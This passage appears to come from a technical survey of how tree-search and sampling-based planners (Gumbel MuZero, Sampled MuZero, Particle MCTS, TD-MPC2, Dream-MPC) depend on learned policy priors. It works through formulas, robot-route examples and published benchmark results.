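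Weichart tested the variance-aware rules on two-armed bandit problems, where the prior was either even or gave the better arm 80%, and on artificial trees, where it was either even or based on the true action values. The rules generally beat their counterparts with both even and informative priors. He then trained agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 64 simulations per move, and tested the learned policies without search. PUCT-V outscored PUCT on Asterix and Seaquest, where chance affects the outcome, and did about as well on the deterministic games. These experiments suggest that the spread of results is useful for dividing visits among plausible actions. They did not directly test a misleading prior, so they don't show whether the spread also helps the search find a good action to which the prior gives almost no probability.

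### Comparing search rules on the same networks

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, address the unreliability of the search values more directly. They study policy improvement operators, which are rules that turn a current policy and a set of value estimates into a better policy. Their operator sets

$$y(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(a)}{\eta(a)}\right), \qquad \eta(a) = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma_A^2(a)}{\tau^2}.$$

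A(a) is the action's advantage, its search value minus the average search value under the prior. The variance σ_A²(a) measures the uncertainty in that advantage, τ² sets how large the true advantages are expected to be, and β sets the penalty for departing from the prior. When σ_A²(a) equals τ², the advantage is weighted half as much as it would be if it were exact. An action with a single high result therefore gains less than an action with the same average over many visits.

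The exponential form comes from reversing the divergence, so that the penalty is KL(y, P) instead of KL(P, y). Under the reversed penalty, an action with a prior of zero stays at zero probability whatever its value, because the formula multiplies by the prior. Small positive priors also take longer to overcome at moderate budgets. In the two-action example, if η equals λ for both actions, the better action gets 1.8% after 50 simulations and 9% after 800, compared with 57% after 800 under AlphaZero's form. After 10,000 simulations it gets about 97%, compared with 88% under AlphaZero's form.

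The baseline for their board-game tests was Gumbel AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaZero that already uses an exponential rule of this kind. It applies one confidence level to all the actions at a node, based on the visit count of the most visited action. Oren and colleagues instead estimate each action's uncertainty from its own visit count. They also tried adding a network output, or head, that predicts a separate value for every action. This matters for exclusion because actions the search has not visited then have their own value estimates.

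To isolate the effect of the search rule, they ran six versions of the search on the same networks, in chess and 9×9 Go. The versions used the new operator, the Gumbel rule or PUCT, each with and without the additional head. Gumbel AlphaZero had trained the networks, so the new operator had no advantage from training. Every version played every other as both colours, from a fixed set of openings and at several search budgets.

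The new operator with the additional head performed best at every budget in both games. PUCT performed worst in almost every setting but gained much more from the head than the Gumbel rule did. This fits the idea that poor default values hurt PUCT, though PUCT never matched the new operator. At the smallest budgets (8 and 24 simulations), the new operator did not consistently match the Gumbel rule. Oren and colleagues used one set of parameters throughout, chosen with 64 simulations in 9×9 Go, and warn against reading the results as a ranking of the rules at any particular budget.

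In a separate experiment, each version also trained its own network. After 34 million frames of training in 9×9 Go, with five training runs per version, the new operator was 107.8 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero without the additional head, which gives it an expected score of about 65% in a match. With the head, which made Gumbel AlphaZero itself weaker, the lead grew to 277 points, or an expected score of about 83%.

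The likely reason is that the head's predictions are noisy, and Gumbel AlphaZero's rule does not down-weight the less reliable ones. Oren and colleagues compared the predictions with the network's evaluation one move later on 8,192 positions. The errors varied more than those of the ordinary value output, and they varied most for the actions that search and training had covered least. The head gives an unlikely action its own estimate instead of a fixed default, but that estimate is least reliable for the actions the policy prior has kept out of the search.

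## Planning over actions sampled from the prior

In the searches described so far, every legal action has a branch at the root, so the search will eventually try an unlikely move if it runs enough simulations. Sampled MuZero and Gumbel MuZero instead use the policy prior to sample a limited number of actions, and consider only those at the root. They cannot choose an action outside the sample, however many simulations they run.

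### How Sampled MuZero searches

Hubert and colleagues designed Sampled MuZero for problems with too many actions to list. Each time the search adds a node to its tree, it does the following:

1. It draws K actions from a proposal distribution β, which is the policy prior or a flattened version of it.
2. It gives each drawn action a weight that corrects for the sampling.
3. It runs PUCT among the drawn actions, using these weights in place of the prior.

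The weights are

$$\hat{P}(a) \propto \frac{\hat{\beta}(a)}{\beta(a)}\,P(a),$$

where P(a) is the prior and β̂(a) is the action's share of the K draws. When β is the prior itself, β and P cancel, and the weight is simply the share of the draws. A likely action has already benefited from its high prior by turning up more often. Multiplying by the prior again would count that advantage twice.

Suppose the hospital robot draws five routes from its prior and gets the main corridor three times, the courtyard once and the tunnel once. The tunnel's weight is then 20%, ten times its prior, and PUCT first tries it within about ten simulations instead of 420. But five draws miss the tunnel 90% of the time. Flattening the prior by taking square roots and rescaling raises the tunnel's chance on each draw from 2% to 9.7%, so five draws miss it only 60% of the time. If the same five routes come up, though,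 the correction reduces the tunnel's weight to 4.4%, and PUCT first tries it after about 90 simulations.

After the search, the program uses the visit counts to choose an action and to train its network, as MuZero does. During training, it adds noise to the prior and the proposal distribution at the root so that unlikely moves sometimes enter the sample.

Hubert and colleagues proved that this procedure approaches the full search as K grows. In practice, fairly small samples worked well. In Go, with 362 possible actions, they tried 15, 25, 50 and 100 draws per node, and 50 came close to the strength of a MuZero that considered every action. On Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, two draws were too few for efficient learning, but three came close to the full search. These results come from a single training run per setting. The experiments also measured only the agents' scores, not how often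 a sample left out the best action. An agent can score well despite frequent omissions if the actions it samples are nearly as good.

### How often the sample misses an action

If an action has probability p on each draw, K independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^K.$$

For p = 0.01 and K = 16, this is about 85%.

| Probability per draw | 5 draws | 16 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
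| 0.1 | 59% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 85% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To include a 1% action with 95% probability, the search needs 299 draws. For a 0.1% action it needs almost 3,000.

Sampled MuZero draws a new set of actions at every node, so the longer a plan is, the more likely the tree is to omit part of it. If a plan needs two successive actions, each with a probability of 0.01, both appear in the tree only about 2% of the time when K is 16. More simulations don't help, because each node keeps the actions sampled when it was added to the tree. A new search from the same position draws new samples and includes a 1% action about one time in seven, so the program will probably examine that action at some point in a long training run.

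Sampling is more likely to miss good actions when controls are continuous. If a humanoid has 21 joints and its policy independently puts each one within an acceptable range 80% of the time, all 21 are within range in only 0.9% of draws. A set of 20 draws then contains no acceptable combination 83% of the time. Real policies can do better by concentrating their probability, and many tasks tolerate errors in some joints. Hubert and colleagues report that Sampled MuZero could learn high-dimensional control tasks with as few as five samples.

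### How far the best of K draws can move from the prior

A limit on the number of draws also limits how much the objective can change the planner's behaviour. Consider a planner that makes K independent draws from the prior and takes the one with the highest score. If y is the resulting distribution over actions, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(y, P) \le \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For K = 16, this is about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

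The bound follows from ranking the draws. Give each draw a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to how its score compares with the scores of other actions from the prior. For a single draw, u is uniform. The highest of K draws has density K u^(K−1), and the divergence of that density from the uniform one is

$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \ln\!\left(K u^{K-1}\right) du = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The bound is exact if no two draws can tie. With a short list of discrete actions, several draws may be the same action, which makes the divergence smaller than the bound. For example, if the best action has a prior of 0.01 and all the others are equally good, choosing the best of 16 draws gives a divergence of only 0.27 nats. Always choosing the best action would give a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

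This bound assumes that the draws are independent and come from the prior, and that each draw's score doesn't depend on the other draws. It also covers only one decision. If the planner draws from a flattened prior, the bound applies to the distance from that flattened distribution. Tree search violates the assumption about scores, because an action's search value depends on how many visits it received in competition with the other sampled actions.

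A looser limit holds for any way of choosing among K independent draws. The planner can choose an action only if it is in the sample, and the probability of that is at most K times the action's prior. The divergence is therefore at most ln K, or 2.77 nats for 16 draws. Neither limit depends on the reward. With 16 draws, the planner chooses an action with a 1% prior in at most 15% of decisions, even if the reward function values that action a million times more highly than the others.

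### Drawing without replacement in Gumbel MuZero

Independent draws waste part of the sample when they repeat an action. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* by drawing actions without replacement. They applied the method to AlphaZero and MuZero, producing Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero.

The policy network outputs a logit for each action, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. The search adds an independent random number to each logit, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long upper tail. The action with the highest total is exactly a random draw from the prior, and the m actions with the highest totals are m successive draws without replacement.

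With two independent draws, the hospital robot includes the tunnel 4% of the time. Without replacement, two draws include it 10.4% of the time, and three always include all three routes. The relative difference is larger when one action dominates. Suppose a Go network gives one move a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other 361. Sixteen independent draws include any particular one of those 361 moves only 0.44% of the time, because most of the draws pick the favourite. Drawing without replacement picks the favourite only once, which raises the figure to 4.2%.

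The best-of-K bound no longer applies because the draws aren't independent. A robot that draws all three routes can take the tunnel every time, which puts its policy 3.9 nats from its prior, whereas the bound for three independent draws is only 0.43 nats.

### Halving the field

Gumbel MuZero must then divide its simulations among the sampled actions. PUCT descends from Rosin's rule, which limits the total loss over all trials. But trying a bad move in a simulation only uses computing time, and the action chosen at the end is what matters. Danihelka and colleagues therefore replaced PUCT at the root with sequential halving, which gives all the remaining actions equal numbers of simulations, discards the worse half and repeats.

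Göttl, Pirnay and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge*, used Gumbel AlphaZero to design chemical plants, and published this schedule for a budget of 200 simulations:

| Round | Actions remaining | Simulations per action | Total per surviving action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
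| 4 | 2 | 28 | 49 |

At the end of each round, the search ranks the actions by

$$G(a) + \mathrm{logit}(a) + \left(50 + \max_b N(b)\right) Q(a),$$

where G(a) is the same Gumbel noise that the search used to draw the sample, and Q is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After the last round, the program plays the action with the higher score.

The prior also affects the choice among the sampled actions. If one action has a hundred times the prior of another, its logit is 4.6 points higher. At the first cut, the score multiplies Q by 53, so a value advantage of 0.087 cancels that lead. By the end, the multiplier is 99 and an advantage of 0.047 is enough. The prior and the noise therefore decide the choice only when the actions' search values are close.

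For Atari, Danihelka and colleagues made the multiplier ten times smaller, which gives the prior much more influence. On Beam Rider, the agent did worse when they made the multiplier too large. They treat Beam Rider as an example of a game in which the screen doesn't show everything that matters. In such games, the prior can contain useful knowledge that the search values lack.

Halving removes actions permanently, so the search cannot correct an early mistake. Each action has only three simulations before the first cut, enough to evaluate the resulting position and two more beyond it. If a sacrifice pays off only after five more moves, the search will probably discard it unless the value function scores those early positions highly enough. PUCT would keep the action in the tree and might come back to it. Below the root, the standard version of Gumbel MuZero still uses PUCT, with every action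 available.

### What the Gumbel guarantee promises

Danihelka and colleagues proved that, if the search values are correct, the action chosen by their method is on average at least as good as one drawn from the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}[q(a_{\text{chosen}})] \ge \sum_a P(a)\,q(a),$$

where q(a) is the true value of action a.

The proof depends on using the same noise for the sampling and the final choice. Let a₀ be the action with the highest sum of logit and noise. It is a random draw from the prior, and it is always in the sample. Every other action has a lower sum, so the search can choose one over a₀ only if it has a higher search value. The chosen action is therefore at least as good as a₀ for every draw of the noise. Averaging over all draws shows that the search does at least as well in expectation as sampling from the prior. This still holds with halving when the values are correct, because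 any action that outranks a₀ at a cut must be at least as good.

For the hospital robot, following the prior gives an average journey of 57.8 seconds. If the robot instead draws two routes without replacement and knows their exact travel times, it takes the tunnel when the sample includes it and the courtyard otherwise, which lowers the average to about 49 seconds. This easily satisfies the guarantee, but the robot still misses the fastest route on nine journeys out of ten. Because the guarantee only compares the planner with its own prior, a planner with a poor prior can satisfy it and still perform badly.

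Accurate values are essential. If the model wrongly estimates the main corridor at 45 seconds instead of 60, the robot prefers it to the courtyard whenever the tunnel is missing. The average journey then takes 57.9 seconds, slightly longer than following the prior without search. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method for robot control, states the same conditions, reliable value estimates and correct backups.

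Considering only the most probable actions is simpler than sampling from the prior, but it can fail even with perfect values. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose values are 0, 0 and 1. A planner that considers only the two most probable actions always earns 0 because it never examines the third, while drawing one action from the prior earns 0.2 on average. If the planner instead samples two actions from the prior without replacement, the sample includes the third action 49% of the time, so the planner earns about 0.49 if the search values outweigh the noise.

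Gumbel MuZero's learning advantage over MuZero was largest at small search budgets. In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. At 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on the full-size board. Because Gumbel MuZero can learn from so little search, *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) could start training with two simulations per move and end with 200. This schedule produced stronger play in 9×9 Go and Othello than spreading the same total budget evenly.

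Considering more candidates can sometimes help more than searching deeper. Göttl and colleagues also tested their trained policy without its value network, using beam search, which extends up to 512 of the most probable partial designs at each step. Beam search produced more complete separations than the tree search for every chemical mixture they tested. The two methods differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it shows that the trained prior gave good designs a high enough probability for beam search to find them.

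### Filling in values for unvisited actions

Training the prior on visit counts would give every unvisited action a target of zero, as in Grill and colleagues' five-simulation searches. Danihelka and colleagues instead assign all of these actions the same estimated value,

$$v_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{1 + N}\left(\hat{v} + N\,\frac{\sum_{a\ \text{visited}} P(a)\,Q(a)}{\sum_{a\ \text{visited}} P(a)}\right),$$

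where N is the total number of simulations and v̂ is the network's value for the position. The fraction is the average search value of the visited actions, weighted by their priors. After 200 simulations, it makes up all but half a percent of the estimate.

The training target then multiplies each action's prior by an exponential of its value, using the same multiplier for Q as in the halving rounds. A visited action gains probability relative to unvisited actions if its value is above v_mix and loses it if its value is below. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which also uses Gumbel AlphaZero, describes a simpler version that gives unvisited actions the value network's estimate alone. In Danihelka and colleagues' tests on 9×9 Go, v_mix worked better than that estimate alone.

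Wu and colleagues also fill in values for untried actions during the search. In Atari they use the average value of the visited actions. In board games they divide the sum of those values by one more than the number of visited actions, as if the search had tried another move and lost. If three visited moves have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an untried move gets 0.5 under the Atari rule and 0.375 under the board-game rule. The lower value makes the search less likely to try new moves.

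Filling in a value for unvisited actions keeps their probabilities from automatically becoming zero, but those probabilities can still fall steeply. If an unvisited action has a prior of 0.5 and a visited one has a prior of 0.01 and a value 0.1 above v_mix, a multiplier of 99 raises the visited action's odds against the unvisited one by a factor of about 20,000. The unvisited action then gets at most about 0.25% of the probability in the training target, even though the search found no evidence against it.

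### Why Particle MCTS acts only on visited actions

The opposite problem arises when the visited actions all have about the same value. Suppose 16 sampled moves together hold 10% of the prior, and each has the same value as the network's estimate for the position. Every move, visited or not, then has the same value, so the training target equals the prior and puts 90% of its probability on moves the search never examined. This is harmless for training, because the search results give no reason to change the prior. But a program that drew its next move from that distribution would usually play a move it had not examined.

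In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) avoid this risk by using different distributions for training and acting. Their program trains the prior on the full distribution, including the filled-in values. To act, it sets the probability of every unvisited action to zero and takes the most probable of the rest. They point out that one bad move can end an episode, as when a robot walks off a cliff or a player makes an immediately losing move. In their training experiment, however, the program drew the first eight moves of each game from the full distribution to add variety.

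Particle MCTS is designed mainly to use parallel computing. Ordinary tree search runs one simulation at a time, and copies that start from the same position tend to repeat one another's work. Particle MCTS runs many simulations, called particles, through the tree at once. Each particle samples its branches from a flattened version of the improved policy, so that the particles spread out. The method then reweights the results to correct for the flattening, much as Sampled MuZero corrects its prior. When several particles reach the same new position, it counts the evaluation only once, because a deterministic network would return the same value each time.

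The method matched or beat two common ways of running tree search in parallel, using the same number of rounds and particles, on board games, simulated robots and several other tasks. Adding particles lets the search examine more of the tree. But on the robot tasks, each node has only a fixed sample of actions from the prior, as in Sampled MuZero, so extra particles cannot reach actions outside that sample.

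### AlphaProof and the missing proof step

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A language model proposes the next steps of a proof, a search explores them, and Lean checks that each one is valid. A step may contain almost any formula, such as a quantity or an intermediate claim, so the program cannot list all the options and the language model has to write each candidate.

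The objective here is very reliable because if Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem as stated in Lean is true, with no value estimate involved. But Lean can only reject invalid steps, not supply missing ones. When the model doesn't propose a step that a proof needs, the search has to find a different proof or run until its time is up. A timeout doesn't show whether the theorem is true, or even that the step was missing, because the search may have had the step among its candidates and spent its time on others.

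At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. It failed on the two combinatorics problems. While the system worked on the contest problems, Google DeepMind continued to train it on variations that the system had generated. This training changes which steps the model is likely to propose, but not what counts as a valid proof in Lean.

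## Policy-guided trajectory sampling in TD-MPC2

Sampled MuZero and AlphaProof can only choose among actions that a learned policy has proposed. TD-MPC2 depends much less on its policy prior for candidates. Fewer than one in twenty of the action sequences it scores come from the prior, and the rest come from a Gaussian distribution that the planner adjusts as it searches. The prior also affects the scores themselves, because TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and estimates later rewards by assuming that the prior chooses the actions.

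### How MPPI searches

In MPPI, the sampling method that TD-MPC2 uses, the planner starts with a guess at a good action sequence, adds random noise to make many variants, and uses the model to score each one. As Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, it then keeps the K best variants and gives each a weight

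$$w_i = \frac{\exp(J_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(J_j/\lambda)},$$

where J_i is the score of variant i and λ is a temperature. The weighted average of the kept sequences becomes the new guess, and their weighted spread sets the noise for the next round:

$$\mu_h = \sum_i w_i\, a_{i,h}, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i w_i\,(a_{i,h} - \mu_h)^2,$$

where a_{i,h} is the action that variant i takes at step h. The planner repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

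Suppose the hospital robot tries three steering angles, 10 degrees left, straight ahead and 10 degrees right, with scores of −60, −59 and −58. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the new guess is almost 6 degrees to the right. At a temperature of 0.1, practically all the weight goes to the best angle. At a temperature of 10, the three weights are nearly equal and the guess moves by less than one degree. At a low temperature, the planner therefore follows its best sample, even if that sample scored well partly by luck, while at a high temperature it averages over many samples.

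### One decision in full

Hansen and colleagues change only one planning setting between tasks, adding extra rounds of search when there are many controls. A decision goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the robot's observation into a latent state z₀, a list of 512 numbers.
2. The policy prior proposes 24 action sequences. It picks an action for z₀, the model predicts the next latent state, the prior picks an action for that state, and so on for three steps.
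3. The planner draws another 488 sequences from a Gaussian, which has its own mean and standard deviation for every control at every step.
4. The model rolls out all 512 sequences and scores them.
5. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, known as elites, weights them with a temperature of 0.5, and refits the Gaussian to them. It holds each standard deviation between 0.05 and 2.
6. The planner repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has done six rounds, or eight if the robot has 20 or more controls.
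7. The robot carries out an action drawn from the final Gaussian's first step, and then plans again.

The score of a sequence is the sum of the predicted rewards R over three steps plus a terminal value Q:

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{2} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^3 Q(z_3, a_3).$$

Here the terminal value depends on the action a₃ as well as the last state. (Q is a network output, unlike AlphaZero's search value Q.) The formula therefore requires four actions, but the Gaussian has means and standard deviations for only the first three, so the policy prior supplies a₃.

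The prior's 24 sequences depend on the current state and not on the Gaussian, so an implementation can draw them once and reuse them in every round. The planner draws new sequences from the Gaussian each round and scores 2,928 of these over six rounds.

At each step, Hansen and colleagues warm-start the Gaussian with the previous solution, shifted by one step, so the old plan for the second action becomes the first guess for the action to take now. Each action enters the plan two decisions before the robot carries it out, and by then it has been through up to 18 rounds of refinement, or 24 on tasks with many controls. A good action that the search found by luck can therefore survive even if the prior never proposes it. Hansen and colleagues describe carrying over both the means and the standard deviations, whereas Serra-Gomez and colleagues mention only the means. If the standard deviations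 carry over too, a search that follows a narrowed plan starts by sampling close to the old solution.

The bounds on the standard deviation keep the search from becoming too narrow or too wide. The minimum of 0.05 preserves some variation even when all the elites agree. The maximum of 2 is very wide if, as is common in these benchmarks, each control runs from −1 to 1. About 62% of the draws from a Gaussian centred on zero would then fall outside the range, and clipping them to −1 or 1 would turn them into full-force actions.

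### How 24 sequences can outweigh 40

The prior supplies 24 sequences, or 4.7% of the population. Even if all 24 are among the 64 elites, the other 40 must come from the Gaussian. But elites with higher scores count more, and the prior's sequences often score well because the prior is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, and Q also supplies most of the score.

Suppose the 24 sequences from the prior all set one control to 0.5, while the 40 elites from the Gaussian average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose also that the scores are equal within each group. The refitted Gaussian then depends on how far the prior's group is ahead:

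| Lead of the prior's sequences | Their share of the weight | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 0.26 points | 50% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1.35 points | 90% | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Some programs multiply the score by the temperature instead of dividing by it, which would raise the two leads to about 1.0 and 5.4 points. Both leads are small either way: in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, a perfect episode earns 1,000 points over 500 decisions, so a sequence can score up to about 200.

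Because the prior has 90% of the weight, the planner also samples all 488 of the next round's Gaussian sequences around 0.45, close to the prior's proposal. It may still find a better action nearby, but it now samples few actions elsewhere.

If none of the policy prior's sequences ranks in the top 64, they get no weight, and the planner updates the Gaussian using only the best samples drawn from it. The limit of ln K nats on how far a planner can move from its prior therefore doesn't apply to TD-MPC2, because that limit depends on every candidate coming from the prior.

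Serra-Gomez and colleagues point out that combining samples from the prior and the Gaussian, which starts out wide, produces two peaks. A single Gaussian cannot represent both. If the prior steers the hospital robot to the left of a bed and the best Gaussian samples pass it on the right, their weighted average runs into the bed. Further rounds usually help, because small differences in score shift the average towards one side and the next samples cluster there, but six rounds don't guarantee that the planner settles on a side.

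### A terminal value that assumes the prior takes over

TD-MPC2 predicts rewards for only three steps, and in many tasks these rewards are a small part of a trajectory's score. Hansen and colleagues set the discount factor based on episode length, which gives 0.99 in the DeepMind Control Suite and 0.95 in their three other sets of tasks. If every step earned the same reward, the three predicted rewards would make up 3% of the score with a discount factor of 0.99 and 14% with 0.95, and the terminal value would make up the rest.

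These percentages overstate the terminal value's role, because only differences between sequences affect the ranking. If all the candidates end in equally good states, the ranking depends only on the three rewards. But in a task such as walking, how good an action is depends mostly on whether the robot keeps its balance later.

The terminal value estimates the return of following the prior, as its training target shows:

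$$q = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(z', p(z')).$$

Here r is the reward the robot received, z′ is the next latent state, p(z′) is the prior's action in that state, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. The target for an action is thus its immediate reward plus the value of following the prior from then on.

This can make the planner reject a good plan that is among its candidates. Suppose the hospital robot plans 10 seconds ahead, which is enough to reach the tunnel door. Going through the tunnel takes another 30 seconds. But if the robot followed the prior from the door, it would enter the tunnel only 10% of the time. Otherwise it would turn back and take the main corridor, which takes 70 seconds from the door. The average is 66 seconds, so the tunnel plan scores −76, including the first 10 seconds, and the main corridor scores −60. The robot takes the corridor, even though the terminal value is exactly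 right for a robot that follows the prior. The terminal value doesn't account for the robot planning again at the door, where it would enter the tunnel if its search included that route.

AlphaZero has less of this problem because its value network learns from games in which search chose the moves. TD-MPC2's prior can also improve with training. If Q is higher for entering the tunnel than for turning back, the prior shifts towards entering, and the value of reaching the door rises. The problem lasts as long as the prior lags behind the planner. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) also links this policy mismatch to value estimates that are too high.

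Errors in the score are a problem even when the prior is good. The planner optimizes a learned estimate of the return and can exploit mistakes in it, as Evers (2026) writes in a master's thesis on planners of this type. A large population makes this more likely. If 512 sequences were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring sequence would look about three points better than it was. At the temperatures discussed above, three points are enough to shift much of the weight.

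### Sampling with one control and with 38

The planner's ability to find sequences beyond the prior's proposals depends on how well the Gaussian samples cover the space of possible sequences. A three-step sequence consists of three numbers for balancing a pole on a cart, which takes one control, and 114 numbers for the simulated dog in the DeepMind Control Suite, which has 38 controls.

If the range of each number in an action sequence is split in half, the cart's three numbers give eight regions, and 488 evenly spread samples would put about 61 in each. The dog's 114 numbers give about 2 × 10³⁴ regions, nearly all of which would contain no samples. TD-MPC2 adjusts for large action spaces only by adding two rounds of sampling, which raises the number of Gaussian samples per decision from 2,928 to 3,904.

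Each round moves the Gaussian, so the planner can reach the right region without sampling it directly at the start. Suppose the best sequence is one standard deviation away from the current mean in every number. The total distance is then 1.7 standard deviations for the cart, which has three numbers, and 10.7 for the dog, which has 114. If the score rises steadily in the right direction, the average of the best 64 out of 488 samples lies about 1.6 standard deviations along the way. One round nearly reaches the target for the cart but covers only 15% of the distance for the dog. Eight rounds would cover the dog's full distance, though with some random drift in the other 113 directions. Real scores don't rise so steadily, and the planner weights the samples unequally, so fewer of them effectively contribute to each average.

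The Gaussian search can improve a sequence in a large space when small changes raise its estimated return, but it is unlikely to find a very different sequence whose actions work only in combination. The prior's 24 sequences are most useful in such cases because the network can propose 38 coordinated actions at once. The warm start also helps by spreading the improvement over several decisions.

### Removing the planner

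Hansen and colleagues tested how much planning contributes by letting the prior choose actions instead. They ran this test and tests of other design choices on three of their hardest tasks: making a simulated dog run, making a humanoid walk, and picking up any of 74 objects. They also ran the tests on an agent trained for 80 tasks. They report that all their design choices contributed meaningfully in both settings.

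Spieler and Behnke give scores for trained TD-MPC2 agents with and without the planner. Each figure averages three training runs, with ten test episodes per run:

| Task | Controls | With planner | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 1 | 848 | 760 |
| Acrobot Swingup | 1 | 595 | 551 |
| Hopper Hop | 4 | 493 | 383 |
| Fish Swim | 5 | 786 | 645 |
| Humanoid Walk | 24 | 899 | 142 |
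| Humanoid Run | 24 | 344 | 65 |
| Dog Walk | 38 | 933 | 298 |
| Dog Run | 38 | 358 | 89 |

The prior alone reaches 78% to 93% of the planner's score on the four tasks with few controls, but only 16% to 32% on the other four. Planning therefore adds the most in the largest action spaces, even though random samples cover the least there. It can do so because the planner improves on the prior and on its own previous plan instead of finding good sequences from scratch, and there is plenty to improve when an agent following the prior alone falls over.

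The agents in this comparison trained with the planner choosing their actions, so their priors had never had to control the robot. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a prior could do if it had also acted alone during training. BMPC, a successor to TD-MPC2, removes most of the gap by training its prior to imitate the planner. On Dog Run, its prior scores 670 alone and 678 with the planner. TD-MPC2's gap is thus due to its weak prior as much as to its strong search.

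Results on the dog also vary a lot between training runs. The average of 358 for Dog Run has a standard deviation of 228 across the three runs, and Serra-Gomez and colleagues report 618 for TD-MPC2 on the same task, from five runs of their own. The prior's average of 89 is still far below both figures.

### Refining the prior's proposals by gradient

MPPI uses only the scores that the model returns. Because the model, the reward predictor and the value function are neural networks, a planner can also calculate how the score would change if each action changed slightly. This gradient gives a direction for all 114 numbers at once, whereas MPPI has to estimate that direction from hundreds of samples. Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, uses the gradient to improve a handful of proposals from the prior.

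For each decision, Dream-MPC draws five sequences from the prior. It mixes each one with the plan from the previous decision, giving the old plan a weight of 10%. It then takes one step uphill,

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\,\nabla_a J,$$

with a step size α of 0.1, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest score. The score is TD-MPC2's, minus a penalty for uncertain values.

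Dream-MPC can therefore consider actions that the prior never proposed, unlike a planner that only picks the best of five draws. But these actions lie close to the proposals. If all five sequences pass the bed on the left, following the gradient can lead to a better path on the left but not to one on the right, because the score falls on the way there. MPPI samples more widely, so it can find a path on the right by chance.

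Spieler and Behnke took agents that had trained with MPPI and replaced the planner at test time. They did this with both TD-MPC2 and BMPC, on eight tasks each from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agent | Prior alone | MPPI | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | TD-MPC2 | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| DeepMind Control | BMPC | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| HumanoidBench | TD-MPC2 | 224 | 761 | 379 |
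| HumanoidBench | BMPC | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | TD-MPC2 | 38% | 67% | 62% |
| Meta-World (success rate) | BMPC | 83% | 58% | 79% |

With TD-MPC2's weaker prior, the gradient step recovers less than a quarter of MPPI's gain on the DeepMind Control tasks and less than a third on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid with 61 controls performs tasks such as balancing and climbing stairs. With BMPC's stronger prior, Dream-MPC beats MPPI on all three benchmarks. Spieler and Behnke conclude that gradient planning needs a good starting point, while MPPI can make up for a poor one because its samples are varied.

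The comparison has weaknesses. Dream-MPC's lead over MPPI on the DeepMind Control tasks is small, and MPPI ran without the uncertainty penalty. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, BMPC's prior did best with no planner. Most of the success rates there come from three runs, each of which either solved the task or failed, so a single run can change the ranking.

Two other tests, again with BMPC agents, separate the effects of the prior and the gradient. On Humanoid Run, the prior alone scored 458. Choosing among a few candidates without a gradient step raised this to 496, and adding the step raised it to 531, so the choice and the gradient contributed about equally. On HumanoidBench's Reach task, in which the robot must touch a given point with its left hand, the gradient contributed much more than the choice did, with corresponding scores of 2,117, 2,362 and 4,348.

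Spieler and Behnke then replaced the prior's proposals with random Gaussian ones. To compensate, they raised the number of sequences from five to 512 and the number of gradient steps from one to five. The score fell only from 596 to 554 on Acrobot Swingup, which has one control, but from 531 to 7 on Humanoid Run, which has 24. With that many controls, the gradient steps barely helped sequences that started far from sensible actions.

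Dream-MPC evaluates the model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for MPPI with six rounds. On Acrobot Swingup, though, the two take almost the same time per decision, with 18.2 milliseconds for Dream-MPC and 18.8 for MPPI, both using BMPC on a desktop graphics card. MPPI can evaluate its 512 sequences in parallel, while calculating a gradient requires an extra pass back through the networks. Dream-MPC might save more time on a robot's onboard computer, which has less capacity for parallel work.

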